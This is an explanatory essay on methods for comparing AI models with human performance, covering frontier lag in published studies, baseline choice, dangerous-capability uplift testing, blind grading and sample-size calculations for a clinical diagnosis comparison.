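Suppose that a paper published in September 2025 tested a model with a score of 135. GPT-5 had come out in August with a score of 150, so a test on the day of publication would have a gap of 15 points. If the test took place in March, when the best model scored, say, 144, the gap is only 9. The longer the assumed delay, the smaller the gap:

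| Assumed delay before publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The first row assumes no delay, which is probably wrong about when the tests took place, but it is useful because it compares nearly every model with the frontier on the day its paper came out. A reader who opened the median paper that day was learning about a model almost 15 points, or about 14 months of progress, behind the best one available.

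For the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an ECI score, the gap can be calculated without estimating when the test took place. Their median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. One possible reason is that researchers typically take much longer than 180 days to publish after testing. Assuming a one-year delay instead would bring the median for all papers close to 3.52. But these papers may also be unusual. The full texts that the audit could retrieve came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was small in 2024. Researchers who record their test dates may also take more care over which model they test. The audit can't separate these explanations, so it provides much better evidence that papers lag behind the frontier than of how far they lag.

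The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv preprints. The 180-day rule may also exaggerate this difference, because it assumes the same delay for both, while journal articles usually take longer to appear. Iacono avoided the need for test dates by measuring how old each study's newest model was on publication day, and found a median of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Slow publication doesn't fully explain the use of older models, since the newest models tested in three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, were between 455 and 722 days old. The cost of newer models and difficulty getting access to them may also contribute, but neither study measured those effects.

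### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. This estimate depends on judgement, and would be 50.2% using one human coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose by about 23% with each year of publication. In fields where a comparison with people would be expected, 8.9% of papers had a gap of at least 12 points, used a bare or poorly documented setup, and made a general claim about AI with no human comparison to support it.

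News reports also generalise from a few models to AI as a whole. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) notes that Bean and colleagues' study of chatbots and the public tested only three models, but sums up its finding as "AI often gave wrong health advice".

An invented example shows how such a claim can spread. In September 2024 a hospital team gives GPT-4o mini 200 patients' medication lists and asks it once, with no tools, to name the dangerous drug combinations. It finds 60% of them, while the hospital's pharmacists, using their usual database, find 90%. The paper, published in August 2025, names the model in its methods section, but the abstract reads "large language models cannot reliably detect dangerous drug combinations". In March 2026 a researcher reads the abstract and writes in a review article that "AI cannot reliably check prescriptions", a broader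 claim that also covers doses and allergies. In October a health ministry cites the review when it advises hospitals that AI cannot do the job.

Each writer stayed close to the previous source, and the original result is still correct. But the ministry's advice is about systems that a hospital could buy in October 2026, and nobody in the chain tested one. GPT-4o was already available on the day of the test, and newer models came out over the next two years. Even GPT-4o mini might have done better with the pharmacists' database. The ministry could still be right, but checking would require giving a current system the same lists and database.

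The same kind of chain can make AI look better than it is. If the strongest model of 2024 had beaten the pharmacists, the review might have said that AI checks prescriptions better than people do, and a hospital might then have bought a product that runs on a cheaper model.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear evidence that papers with unfavourable conclusions about AI had tested weaker models than papers with favourable ones. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in unfavourable papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an uncertainty range from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. In journals alone, they were 0.90 points further away, and among arXiv preprints they were 1.72 points closer. These differences are all small compared with the median gap to the frontier of 10.45 points.

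Gringras and Salahshoor note that a large gap between the model a paper tested and the frontier does not make the paper's conclusion wrong, and they did not rerun any of the tests. Some old failures persist in newer models. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checks an autobiography that AI wrote in 2025 against records of the person's life. Two 2026 models were given the same material for a sample of 60 days, and their accounts also failed the check for every day.

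Authors can't prevent all delay, but they can limit their conclusions to what they tested. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which came out in November, reports how much four OpenAI models' answers varied between runs in the spring of 2025. It gives the dates and does not claim that newer models are equally unstable. Rerunning an old test may be impossible. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten were no longer available by August 2026, so they could not be tested alongside their successors.

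### Medical trials and their models

In medicine, some of the most rigorous studies have tested some of the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. Where a title or abstract named a model, they measured the time from the newest model's release to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026. (The *Science* paper on o1-preview and doctors, at 19 months, was close to that average.)

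Part of the rise is automatic, because a model that gets no new versions becomes three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They switched to newer models, but only fast enough to offset 56% of the ageing.

The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference more to the choice of model than to the slow pace of trials. In their data, 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs.

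That argument is weaker than it looks. A team that started a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was current, and published two years later would count as having chosen a discontinued family. If a paper named a family still in development, such as GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues dated the model by the family's latest release before publication, so a slow trial of an early GPT-4 would look up to date. The second finding also rests on only 22 trials, and they acknowledge that it can't rule out an effect of slow research.

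Only half of the trials that named a model gave a version or other details that identified what they had tested. The family name alone is little help because versions can perform differently. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of mental health studies for treating "GPT-4" as a single model. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accept the point in *Authors’ Reply*, though their review had recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them.

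Pooling studies of different ages also makes overall win rates hard to interpret. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. AI outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. These comparisons cover almost four years of models, and the results depended strongly on the people's training and how realistic the task was, so 33% is not the chance that a current model would beat a doctor. Only 1,048 of the studies used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The studies without real patient data used simulated cases or exam-style questions.

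### Are older and cheaper models the right ones to test?

Hospitals and schools often don't use the strongest model, because it may cost too much or their software may come with an older one built in. *Battle of the Bots*, a study of AI on bone and joint infections, tested free versions first because most people use those.

Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to compare each paper's model with the best one at a moderate price, but they lacked the historical prices. Their audit instead measures how far each paper's model was behind the best one available to the public. It doesn't measure the gap between the papers' models and those that hospitals and schools were using, which could be much smaller.

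This argument is a better defence of testing cheap models than of relying on old results. Companies regularly replace the models behind their free chatbots, so a test from 2024 may not describe the free chatbot that pupils use in 2026. Even when the tested model is still in use, the result supports a conclusion only about that product. If a school finds that its chatbot marks essays badly, it has good reason to stop using it for marking, but it still doesn't know whether a stronger model would mark them well.

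## When is an unequal comparison the right one?

A school that is deciding whether to keep its chatbot should test that chatbot, even if a stronger one exists, and compare it with its own teachers, even if better teachers exist. The result would be nearly useless for predicting what chatbots will be able to do in five years. How much a mismatch matters depends on the question:

| Question | AI to test | People to compare it with |
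|---|---|---|
| What should we use today? | The product on offer, as its users would run it | Whoever would otherwise do the job, with their usual tools |
| What could AI do if developed further? | The best system available, well equipped, on the same test each time | People with equivalent preparation, tools and time |
| How much risk does a model pose? | The model at its most capable, as a determined attacker would run it | The same attackers with everything they could get without it |
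| Does AI have a human-like ability? | A model freed from obstacles unrelated to the ability | Ordinary people under the same conditions |

### One trial, two answers

Surgeons have the same problem when they test a new operation. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009) describes a randomised trial in which D2, a newer operation for stomach cancer, caused more complications than the older one. Earlier studies had found otherwise, and critics argued that the surgeons in the trial were still learning.

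Suppose that the old operation causes complications in 15% of patients. With the new one, each surgeon has complications in 30% of the first 20 operations and in 10% of all later ones. If every surgeon in the trial performs the new operation 40 times, its complication rate is:

(20 × 30% + 20 × 10%) / 40 = 20%

A patient who gets one of these surgeons at random should choose the old operation, because its complication rate is 15% rather than 20%. But a practised surgeon has a third fewer complications with the new operation than with the old one, so the new operation isn't worse in general. The trial's records would show this if the researchers had noted the order of the operations, and Cook prefers that kind of analysis in principle. The alternative is to admit only practised surgeons. One trial of hernia repair required ten previous keyhole operations and five more under supervision, which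 makes the comparison fairer to the new method but less representative of an ordinary hospital.

Cook distinguishes improvements in the technology from improvements in each surgeon's skill. Results with AI can improve in both ways, because companies release better models and users get better at working with them. The slowdown in METR's first programming trial is good evidence about the effect of giving early-2025 tools to people who were mostly new to the AI editor, but poor evidence about what the same people could do with better tools and a year of practice.

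### The case for comparing what is available

People choosing between an AI and a doctor have to take the AI with its faults and the doctor with a waiting list. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick proposes asking whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. For many people, he writes, "the Best Available Human is nobody". By his standard, a remote village should not reject a diagnostic program just because a specialist in the capital would do better.

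Even then, people usually have some alternative to AI. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who mostly searched the internet did at least as well as people with a chatbot. When GPT-4 was the leading public model, Mollick himself did not think AI could yet handle health care or education well or safely.

An as-available comparison also has to cover everything that matters to the buyer. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* that a hospital may not have enough reason to adopt a program that beats radiologists on a test set, because administrators also care about safety, bias and rare conditions.

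### The case for equal conditions

An as-available result doesn't show why one side won, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when conditions change. If a program loses because the clinic has slow internet, a faster connection may be enough to fix the problem, but if it loses because it can't recognise early disease, developers have to improve the program. Forecasters need to tell these cases apart. They also need to keep the test the same across models, or they may mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

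Scientific claims about ability need matched conditions for a similar reason. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models on long sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

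Deciding which obstacles to remove can be hard. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter.

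Millière and Rathkopf treat an obstacle as incidental if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested, so counting is incidental to analogy. Without a rule like this, defenders of AI could blame every failure on an incidental obstacle. Matching scores are also inconclusive because people and models may solve the same problem in different ways, as *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns. Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model that sums numbers reliably by an unfamiliar method can still add.

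### Why risk tests favour the AI

Evaluators deliberately give an AI every advantage when they want to know how much harm it could help someone do. The European Union's code of practice for AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires the companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what potential misusers could do. That can mean giving the model tools, more computing power or extra training.

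One reason is that an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Suppose that a model produces a workable plan in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one workable plan in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A single-attempt test would probably find nothing. An attacker still has to recognise which plan works, and in biology that may require a laboratory.

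The risk that a model adds depends on how much better an attacker does with it than without it, which researchers call *uplift*:

uplift = success with the model − success with the best alternative

Suppose novices complete 30% of a dangerous procedure with the model, 25% with a search engine and older models, and 5% with no help. A realistic attacker already has the search engine and older models, so the uplift is 5 percentage points. Comparing against people with no help would give 25 points, which greatly overstates the danger. Strong elicitation is a sensible precaution, but a weak human baseline only describes an attacker without internet access.

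Expert baselines can mislead in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. At work, a virologist can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, so 22.1% may understate what virologists can do. The review also notes that such a score does not show that a model can carry out experiments from start to finish.

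Two studies of novices show how large that difference can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked with AI for up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks and beat expert baselines on several benchmarks. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 participants, found that AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks in a real laboratory, though they made modest progress on intermediate steps. According to the trial's report, the result should not be used as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices using mid-2025 models, and a skilled attacker with a newer model might gain more.

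Some developers compare a new model with one that attackers can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, an existing model, to a novice planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial did not test the plans in a laboratory. This as-available comparison suits a decision about a single release. However, if ten developers released models in turn, and each model added 3 points to attackers' success over the previous one, every release would look nearly harmless even though together they would add 30 points. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, would reveal the total.

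### Average, expert or team?

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Jakob Nielsen (2023) argues that AI is useful once it outperforms the average person who normally does the task. The best expert can't treat everyone, and waiting for a perfect AI leaves people with the service they have now. This is a good argument against demanding that a program beat the world's best radiologist. But Nielsen compares AI with "unaided humans", and most professionals have tools and colleagues.

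An average can also give the wrong answer for particular places. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) gives an example in which a person with only basic training misreads 15% of X-rays, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors 2%. Suppose a junior doctor runs one clinic and an experienced doctor runs another, with the same number of patients at each. A program with an 8% error rate fails Nielsen's test, because the doctors' average is 7.5%. But using the program only in the junior doctor's clinic would lower the average error across both clinics to 6.5%. Mollick's standard gives the right answer because it compares the program with whoever is available in each place.

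Ng also chooses the team's 2% as the human baseline, but he uses it to estimate how much of a program's error is avoidable. Since a team can achieve 2%, an error rate of 2% or lower is possible, and a program with an 8% error rate has at least 6 percentage points of avoidable error. Developers who compared it only with junior doctors might stop improving it too soon. In his lecture *understanding human level performance*, Ng accepts that beating a typical doctor may be enough to justify using a system in some settings.

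Safety is another argument for a stricter baseline than the average. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch some of them. A program used in a thousand clinics can make the same mistake in all of them, and its average error rate would not show this.

The baseline for claims about human-like ability should be ordinary people's performance, including their mistakes. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, critics have examined machines' scores closely but paid little attention to the human baseline. Researchers also need to define "ordinary people", because psychologists have relied heavily on educated participants from rich Western countries.

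### Is a completely fair comparison impossible?

Canaan and colleagues argue that a contest could be fair on all seven of their dimensions only if the machine were essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. In chess, they argue, taking away each of the program's advantages as "mere calculation" would leave nothing that could count as playing well, while giving the human all the same aids could end with one program choosing the moves for both sides.

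If fairness means equality in everything, the argument is sound, but no match between two people is fair either, since one has usually practised more or has a better memory. Canaan and colleagues also describe a more ordinary standard, by which a contest is unfair if one side benefits substantially from circumstances that should not affect the result. Those circumstances depend on the question. Reaction speed should not affect the result in a test of StarCraft strategy, but it should count in a test of automatic brakes because buyers want brakes that react quickly.

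Partial matching is useful because removing a difference rules out one explanation for the result. AlphaZero's rematch against Stockfish, for example, showed that Stockfish's poor settings could not explain AlphaZero's whole lead. Where matching is impossible, researchers can sometimes estimate how much the remaining difference could matter. If it could account for at most 10 points of a 30-point lead, it cannot have changed who won. Giving a machine every human limit would make the contest perfectly fair, but the result would reveal little about the machines that people build.

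### Buxton's law

Even a well-chosen comparison can come at the wrong time. In health technology assessment, the field that advises health services on what to adopt, Buxton's law holds that it is always too early for rigorous evaluation until suddenly it is too late. At first, the technology is still changing and its users are still learning, so a poor result seems unfair. Later, doctors are so convinced that the technology works that they won't assign patients to the old treatment. Cook's example is keyhole gallbladder removal, which spread rapidly before randomised trials took place. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* points out that waiting for firm evidence can also harm patients, who may go without something that works.

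Evidence rarely comes too late to be of any use. Surgeons had been tying off an artery in the chest for about 20 years when two small trials found that the operation worked no better than a placebo operation, and it was still worth stopping then.

Fast model releases probably make the problem worse. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service, has a quick procedure that allows new health technology to be used while companies collect more evidence. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE’s early value assessment*, report that the first assessment takes about six months and the evidence collection most commonly three years. If the best AI models kept gaining about 12.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they have recently, their scores would rise by about 37 points in those three years, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

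METR's first programming trial was too early, since many of the developers were still new to the AI tools. By the second trial, about a year later, it was too late, because many developers didn't want to work without them.

Some evaluations remain useful even when the technology changes quickly. An automatic test can be repeated on each new model in hours, and Waymo's fleet drives enough in a few days to allow a check of its injury rate. For outcomes that take longer to measure, Cook describes "tracker trials", which randomly assign patients from the start and record each change to the technology as it happens. As of 2009, nobody had run a complete one. The design suits AI because results from older versions can still reveal problems that a new model won't fix, such as clinicians ignoring its advice.

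### Should people and AI take the test together?

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want researchers to shift their main effort from contests between people and AI to tests of the two working together. They argue that contests steer developers towards replacing workers, and neglect skills such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a worse partner, because people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong.

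Such tests are slow and expensive, and results vary with participants' skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quick tests of AI alone for screening, simulated users for early development, and real participants for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users can't replace real ones. Bean and colleagues' results support this, since their simulated patients did far better than real people.

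A team's score is also hard to interpret without the scores of its members. On the older diagnostic cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than doctors without it, but GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. Without that last score, the result would look like a small success for teamwork, when in fact the teams were wasting most of what the AI could offer. The experiment that Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose, in which programmers would fix problems in open-source software, includes people alone and AI alone as well as two kinds of team.

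They also concede that driverless cars need thorough testing on their own. Other road users and the staff who monitor the fleet still affect the result, but there is no driver to correct the software's mistakes. The same is true of a coding agent that works overnight and releases its changes before anyone reads them.

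## What would a fair comparison protocol require?

Doctors at a group of clinics send puzzling cases to a colleague, who reads the notes and replies with the most likely diagnosis. The managers want to know whether an AI system could do this job. For a fair test, they have to decide before anyone sees a score who takes part, what each side may use, who marks the answers and which result would count against the AI.

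Published standards help with much of this, but nearly all of them are reporting standards. A study could meet all their requirements and still compare a fully equipped AI with doctors who have no reference books, as long as it disclosed that.

### State the claim and the decision

"AI diagnoses better than doctors" is too vague to test. The managers could instead claim, "From our patients' written notes, this system gives the right diagnosis at least as often as our doctors do with their usual references." This specifies the patients, the AI system, the doctors and the conditions. The managers need an as-available comparison because they are choosing between options they could use now. If they wanted doctors to use the AI as an assistant when answering colleagues, they would have to test doctors working with the AI.

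The people running a comparison should also write down which result would change their minds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. At a minimum, developers must state what evidence would have significantly changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

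The clinics might decide to keep the present arrangement unless they can rule out that the AI is more than 5 percentage points less accurate. Without such a rule, a manager can call a 4-point deficit "about as good" or a failure, depending on whether they like the product.

### Record the maturity of each side

| | AI system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | On sale for four months | Licensed, with 12 years' experience on average |
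| Evidence so far | Supplier's tests on published cases | Years of daily use, but no record of errors |
| Elicitation | Supplier's recommended settings and tools | Usual references, but no practice with the test software |

Writing this down helps the managers see which differences to remove. The doctors need practice with the test software because they would not have to use it in their ordinary work. The comparison should not adjust for the AI's short time on the market, because the clinics would be buying the AI as it is now.

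For the AI column, the most detailed checklist is VERSIO-AI, which Gringras and Salahshoor proposed after finding that most published studies test models well behind the frontier. Its 13 items fall into four blocks:

- **Identification:** the exact model version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test.
- **Context:** why the researchers chose this model over its stronger or cheaper siblings, whether their claim concerns the frontier or a particular kind of product, and what they compared the model with.
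- **Settings:** reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and prompting.
- **Interpretation:** sampling settings, the number of runs per question, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the model version, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. Supplying all three would take about two sentences. But their separate specification for the same checklist calls for rejection if the version or test date is missing, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date should be required either way, because without it readers can't tell how far the model was behind the frontier.

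VERSIO-AI has one item on what the AI was compared with, and it covers only the comparator's presence, type and version. A paper could meet it with the words "compared with 12 physicians", so a fair protocol needs another standard for describing the doctors.

### Choose and prepare the people

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites the review for several common faults: researchers test small or easily recruited groups, give people and models different questions, and leave out the uncertainty of the human score.

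A newer audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 101 papers that introduce tests in which AI answers questions about images. It found that 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for human participants. Kang and colleagues point out that the original tests may have been careful, but nobody can recover the conditions from the papers.

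STREAM has the most usable list of what to report about a human baseline:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing that summary, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

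All of this has to appear in the report itself, even if another organisation ran the human test. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against poorly motivated or poorly equipped groups. In the clinics' test, such a group would make the AI look more useful than it is.

The clinics should draw participants at random from the doctors who now answer colleagues' requests, because volunteers might be unusually keen or confident. The doctors should practise on about ten cases with feedback, be paid for their time, and skip any patient they have treated.

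People need more preparation when a task is unfamiliar. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn paid experts to read up first, but showed them only a rough summary of the problem until they had written a short literature review. This let the experts learn the background without starting the task early.

### Could one scale cover all people?

Romero and colleagues want to replace small groups of participants with the population of the world. Their proposal has separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and places each question at a level that depends on how many people could answer it:

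level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would succeed)

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in 10 could answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. An AI that can answer level 3 questions in reasoning but only level 1 questions in social understanding would then have a profile that readers could compare across tests.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They take results from existing tests, such as the PISA tests for 15-year-olds, and give a language model the question, the success rate, and a description of who took the test. They then ask it to estimate the success rate for the whole world.

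The method was tested by giving language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore made it harder to tell which TIMSS questions were difficult.

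That is a serious weakness, because extending results to the whole world is a much bigger step than extending them from one group of schoolchildren to all the children who took the same test. The scales also need work. In comprehension, for example, people found questions at the higher levels hardly more difficult than questions at the lower ones.

Even a perfect world scale would not help the clinics much, because most people have no medical training. An AI could outdo 99% of humanity at diagnosis and still be worse than every doctor on the staff. The scale is better suited to broad claims about "human-level" AI, which are now often based on comparisons with whoever happened to take part in a test.

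### Elicit the AI

STREAM requires developers to describe how they prompted the model, whether they generated several answers and picked the best, and which tools and scaffold they used. For full credit, they must also describe how they designed the prompts and what limits they set on compute. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that documentation of elicitation was one of the industry's weaker areas.

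Small handicaps can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine settings each leave the AI with 95% of its previous performance. If the effects are independent, the AI keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its original performance. If each setting leaves 90%, it keeps only 39%. They caution that real settings interact, so one can partly make up for another.

The clinics should start with the supplier's recommended setup, let an engineer adjust it using 100 old cases, and record how many hours the adjustments take. They should then freeze the setup before anyone runs the test cases. Otherwise someone can keep changing the instructions until the AI does well on those particular patients.

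STREAM suggests reporting both a model's average score and its best. The best score matters in a weapons test, since an attacker can try repeatedly, but the average matters for the clinics because a doctor will normally ask once and has no way to pick out the best answer. A refusal or a crash should count as a wrong answer, because the doctor gets no diagnosis.

### Match or vary tools and time

Kang and colleagues showed how much test conditions can change a human baseline. They gave people 960 questions about images. Participants who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. When people read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second.

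Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition for comparisons because it is closer to how researchers test models. Scores under that condition still fall short of the best people can do. On a set of questions about small details in large images, participants scored 60.6%, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two tests used different answer formats and shared only some questions, but participants also could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

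If nobody knows which conditions matter, it is best to vary them. The clinics could test both sides with and without help on the same cases. "Help" means reference books and online references for the doctors, and search and a medical database for the AI. Suppose the results are:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60% | 75% |
| AI system | 72% | 80% |

These four scores allow six comparisons:

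| Comparison | Difference in points | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AI with tools, doctors with references | AI leads by 5 | The clinics' decision |
| AI without tools, doctors without references | AI leads by 12 | What each can do from memory |
| AI with tools, doctors without references | AI leads by 20 | Only for places where doctors have no references |
| AI without tools, doctors with references | AI trails by 3 | Only for places where the AI can't have tools |
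| Doctors with and without references | References add 15 | Whether to improve the doctors' references |
| AI with and without tools | Tools add 8 | Whether the tools are worth paying for |

A supplier could advertise the AI's 20-point lead and a critic could publish its 3-point deficit, and both figures would be correct. With all four scores, readers can see that 15 of the 20 points come from taking away the doctors' references. They can also see that the AI's lead shrinks from 12 to 5 points when both sides get help because the doctors gain 15 points and the AI gains only 8.

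A doctor may remember a case, so no doctor should diagnose the same case twice. Each doctor can work on half of the cases with references and half without, and the organisers can swap the halves for the next doctor. Kang and colleagues did something similar with 96 versions of their test, so that every question appeared under every condition. The cases also have to be unpublished, or the doctors or the AI could look up the answers.

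As with tools, the clinics should give doctors the time they normally take, say 15 minutes per case, and record how long each answer took. If the managers suspect that haste causes mistakes, they can allow 30 minutes for a random subset of cases and see whether accuracy rises.

### Score blind

A grader deciding whether "viral inflammation of the heart" matches "myocarditis" may favor answers from colleagues or from machines. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, has people who do the work being tested grade the answers in random order, without knowing who produced them. At least two grade each task, and another settles disagreements.

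The protocol also requires the graders to agree often enough. It measures this with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A measure can influence the decision only if kappa, the graders' agreement corrected for chance, is at least 0.6. Suppose that two graders each mark 75% of answers correct and agree on 85% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.6, which only just passes. If kappa is lower, the researchers have to revise the scoring guide without changing the AI.

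Removing names is often not enough to blind graders, because AI writing has a recognisable style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compared AI systems with each other, displayed all answers in identical formatting. For *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each read five pairs of case reports, with one report in each pair written by AI and the other published. They chose the better report and guessed which was which. Such guesses are a good check on blinding. With 160 guesses, 68 to 92 correct would be compatible with chance. If graders do much better than that, researchers should check whether they gave different scores to the answers they recognised.

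*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) combines several of these precautions. The AI and practising audiologists questioned the same simulated patients in 58 cases, and four other audiologists scored the transcripts on 21 criteria without knowing which side had produced each transcript. The AI's developers had also used scoring criteria to build it. If a test uses criteria that also guided the AI's development, the human participants should get to study them too.

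Blind graders still need a reliable answer key. If the "right" diagnosis is the one a clinic doctor wrote in the record, any mistake in the record will count against an AI that got the case right. The clinics should use cases where a later test, operation or specialist settled the diagnosis.

### Decide how many cases

Suppose that the AI's true accuracy is 80% and the doctors' is 75%, both with help. The managers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. If each side gets its own set of cases, the number of cases per side is:

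*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The two sides together need about 2,180 cases, and detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many.

Giving both sides the same cases reduces the number. A patient whom both diagnose correctly, or both get wrong, doesn't help to separate them. If *q* is the share of cases that only one side gets right, the total number of cases is:

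*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Cases that only one side gets right | Total cases needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1,090 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 15% | 460 |

The first row applies if the doctors' success on a case is independent of the AI's. Even then, pairing halves the total number of patients needed, because each patient is used to test both the doctors and the AI. Usually the same patients are hard for both, so *q* is smaller and the saving is larger. A pilot with 50 to 100 cases gives a rough estimate of *q*.

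These formulas treat every answer as independent, but one doctor's answers all depend on that doctor's skill. If individual doctors' accuracy typically varies by 10 points around the average, the average of five randomly chosen doctors will typically be off by 4.5 points (10/√5), however many cases they read. With 20 doctors, the typical error falls to 2.2 points. A study with thousands of cases but only three doctors therefore measures those three very precisely but gives a poor estimate of the profession's average accuracy.

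The managers claimed that the AI is right "at least as often", so they don't need to prove that it is better. They can use a non-inferiority test, in which they first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The AI passes if the whole uncertainty range lies above that limit. With a margin of 5 points, an AI that is 1 point behind passes if the range runs from 4 points behind to 2 ahead, but an AI that is 2 points ahead fails if the range runs from 6 behind to 10 ahead, because it could be worse than the managers would accept.

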